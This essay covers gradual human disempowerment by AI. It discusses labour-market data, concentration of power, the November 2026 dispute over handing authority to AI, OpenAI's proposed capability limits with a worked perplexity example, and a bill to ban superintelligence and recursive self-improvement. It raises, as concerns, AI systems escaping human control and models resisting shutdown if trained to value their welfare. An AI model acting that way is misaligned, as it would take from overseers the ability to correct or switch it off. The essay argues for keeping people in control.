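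*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technical progress would continue uninterrupted while people steadily lost power. That assumption may be wrong, because millions of people who lost their incomes could still vote to tax AI companies or stop new data centres. Kulveit and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that AI-funded lobbying and persuasion would make it harder for people to organise, but nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

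Aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes would not solve the problem, since the 100 firms in the example all get what they asked for. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the response would have to come after deployment, in how society absorbs AI and whether people can meet their needs. That requires government action, but a deployer can help by keeping some important decisions with people who would know how to take back the decisions given to AI.

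### Jobs and power today

The evidence on jobs is mixed. In August 2026, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement of workers in the United States, but they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else may explain part of the pattern.

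The share of income that goes to workers is a more direct test of gradual disempowerment. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December. This put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The figure is not comparable with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite, which comes from a different data series, and it does not show that AI caused the fall. But if AI keeps spreading and this share keeps falling, their theory will look stronger.

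Employers influence these results when they decide what AI is for. The firm could use its agent to replace half its clerks, or keep them and chase the debts it had never had time to collect. If it stops hiring trainees, it saves money now but may have nobody able to supervise the agent in ten years. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wants employees to have a formal role in deciding how their workplace adopts AI, because they know how the work gets done. Staff who expect to lose their jobs will not always give neutral advice, but they are likely to know which exceptions the manual leaves out. OpenAI also proposes unemployment support that would start automatically when warning indicators passed set thresholds.

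AI companies warn about concentrated power. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* opposes concentrating power among a few companies, governments or individuals. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports similar worries from the company's chief executive. These are statements of intent, and OpenAI would be one of the few companies holding that power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic put its total potential market at $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world's annual output. The figure is part of a sales pitch to investors, but it shows how much of the economy one company hopes to serve.

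In June, one government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone, and customers around the world learned how much they depended on decisions made in two American offices. But OpenAI had a model with comparable hacking ability within five months of Anthropic's preview, so a technical lead may not last. Deployers can reduce their dependence by keeping their records in a form that a second supplier's model can use, and by testing once a year that they can change suppliers.

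### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article collected past remarks by Amodei. In February he had said that society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distributed resources according to their own judgement of what to reward, perhaps derived from human values. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

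Rival executives had already been arguing publicly for human control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, rejected any "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern, which he called "a terrible idea", from letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that more autonomy for AI was clearly desirable in many such cases and would save many lives. But he also thought society might need to slow some deployments to limit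 job losses, and to restrict AI's freedom to build more powerful AI.

He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

The stated positions on governing are close. Castro reports that Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". The dispute is partly over whether to believe Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing supports handing over control and that other Anthropic leaders have supported it more explicitly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, considers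 the denial consistent with everything else he knows Amodei to have said publicly.

Amodei's distinction is sound, but some life-critical decisions, such as which patient gets the last intensive-care bed, are neither ordinary tasks nor government. An AI might make such choices more consistently than a tired doctor, but people should still decide whether to favour the youngest patient, the sickest or the one most likely to recover.

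A harder question for every company is whether it could keep people in control of a superintelligence it built. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, reports his view that insiders believe this because it seems inevitable, not because they all think it good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with somebody building AI at a large company who did not want rule by a benevolent AI but saw no alternative. Mowshowitz argues that companies reject this outcome without a better plan, and that the only stable alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. He may be too pessimistic, but a company that says people will stay in control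 should explain how.

### Proposed limits and bans

Five days after the Axios report, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It gives human empowerment as the reason both for this limit and for continuing to build AI. It also weighs commercial, national and human interests, and treats competition as a protection against concentrated power.

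The proposal has two principles. The first is that limits on how far superintelligence can exceed people's abilities should loosen as safety methods improve and those abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible place to start, since AISI has found that monitoring is already getting harder.

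OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n).

Suppose a model assigns four words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the words better.

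Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to fake if the test text is new. But it is an awkward measure of how far AI exceeds people, because even language models that could not do most people's jobs have long been better than people at predicting the next word. It is also little help in identifying particular dangers, since two models could predict text equally well even if one had much more training in hacking.

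Constantin points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, concludes that the proposal amounts to no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal as it stands, but the requirement to prove safeguards before each step could become a real limit if a government adopted it and chose the numbers.

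Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

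A ban on superintelligence alone would come too late if nobody recognised such a system until it had been built, so the bill has to cover earlier signs. Covering more signs may also restrict more ordinary products. An American law would not stop a foreign developer, although it would bind some of the companies closest to building superintelligence.

Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Amodei partly agrees. His outline for legislation includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside companies. Lawmakers would still have to distinguish an AI that designs its successor from one that fixes a bug in a researcher's code, but it is easier to check whether developers follow a rule about how they work than whether a system meets a definition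 of superintelligence.

### Who has standing to decide

Developers' knowledge of their systems gives them no special authority to decide how everybody else should live. Karpf asks why the AI industry should police itself when Amodei, who wants to slow the race, runs the company that is winning it. Lovely (2026) goes further in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, arguing that trying to replace people with machines is incompatible with democracy because nobody voted for it.

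Societies have adopted most technologies without a vote, including some that eliminated whole trades, so an AI deployment can be legitimate without one. A firm can decide for itself to let an AI agent match its invoices, as long as it follows the law and pays for any damage. Decisions about people need rules that those affected helped make, which usually means legislation and a right of appeal. Giving AI the power to govern would require at least as much consent as changing a constitution, and later voters would have to be able to reverse it.

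OpenAI's leaders have accepted much of this in principle. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* describes an earlier proposal in which the public would set limits and users would control their AI within them. Elections are a slow way to set those limits when models change every few months, and voters in one country cannot consent on behalf of another. These problems are reasons to avoid irreversible steps while institutions catch up, and they do not entitle a company to take such steps by itself.

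### Whether AI systems have interests of their own

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective from 12 November. Business Standard reported that the ban covers only extreme cases and allows ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake.

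Suleyman argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot, he also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will become very hard to control. That is a serious objection to some kinds of training, particularly if a model learned to resist being switched off. It is a weaker objection to a rule about how users behave, because such a rule barely burdens them and leaves people free to correct or shut down the model.

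Even if AI systems turned out to have interests, that would not mean they should govern. People have duties to animals and young children but don't let them vote. Likewise, a deployer can forbid staff to torment a chatbot for fun and still keep the authority to turn it off.
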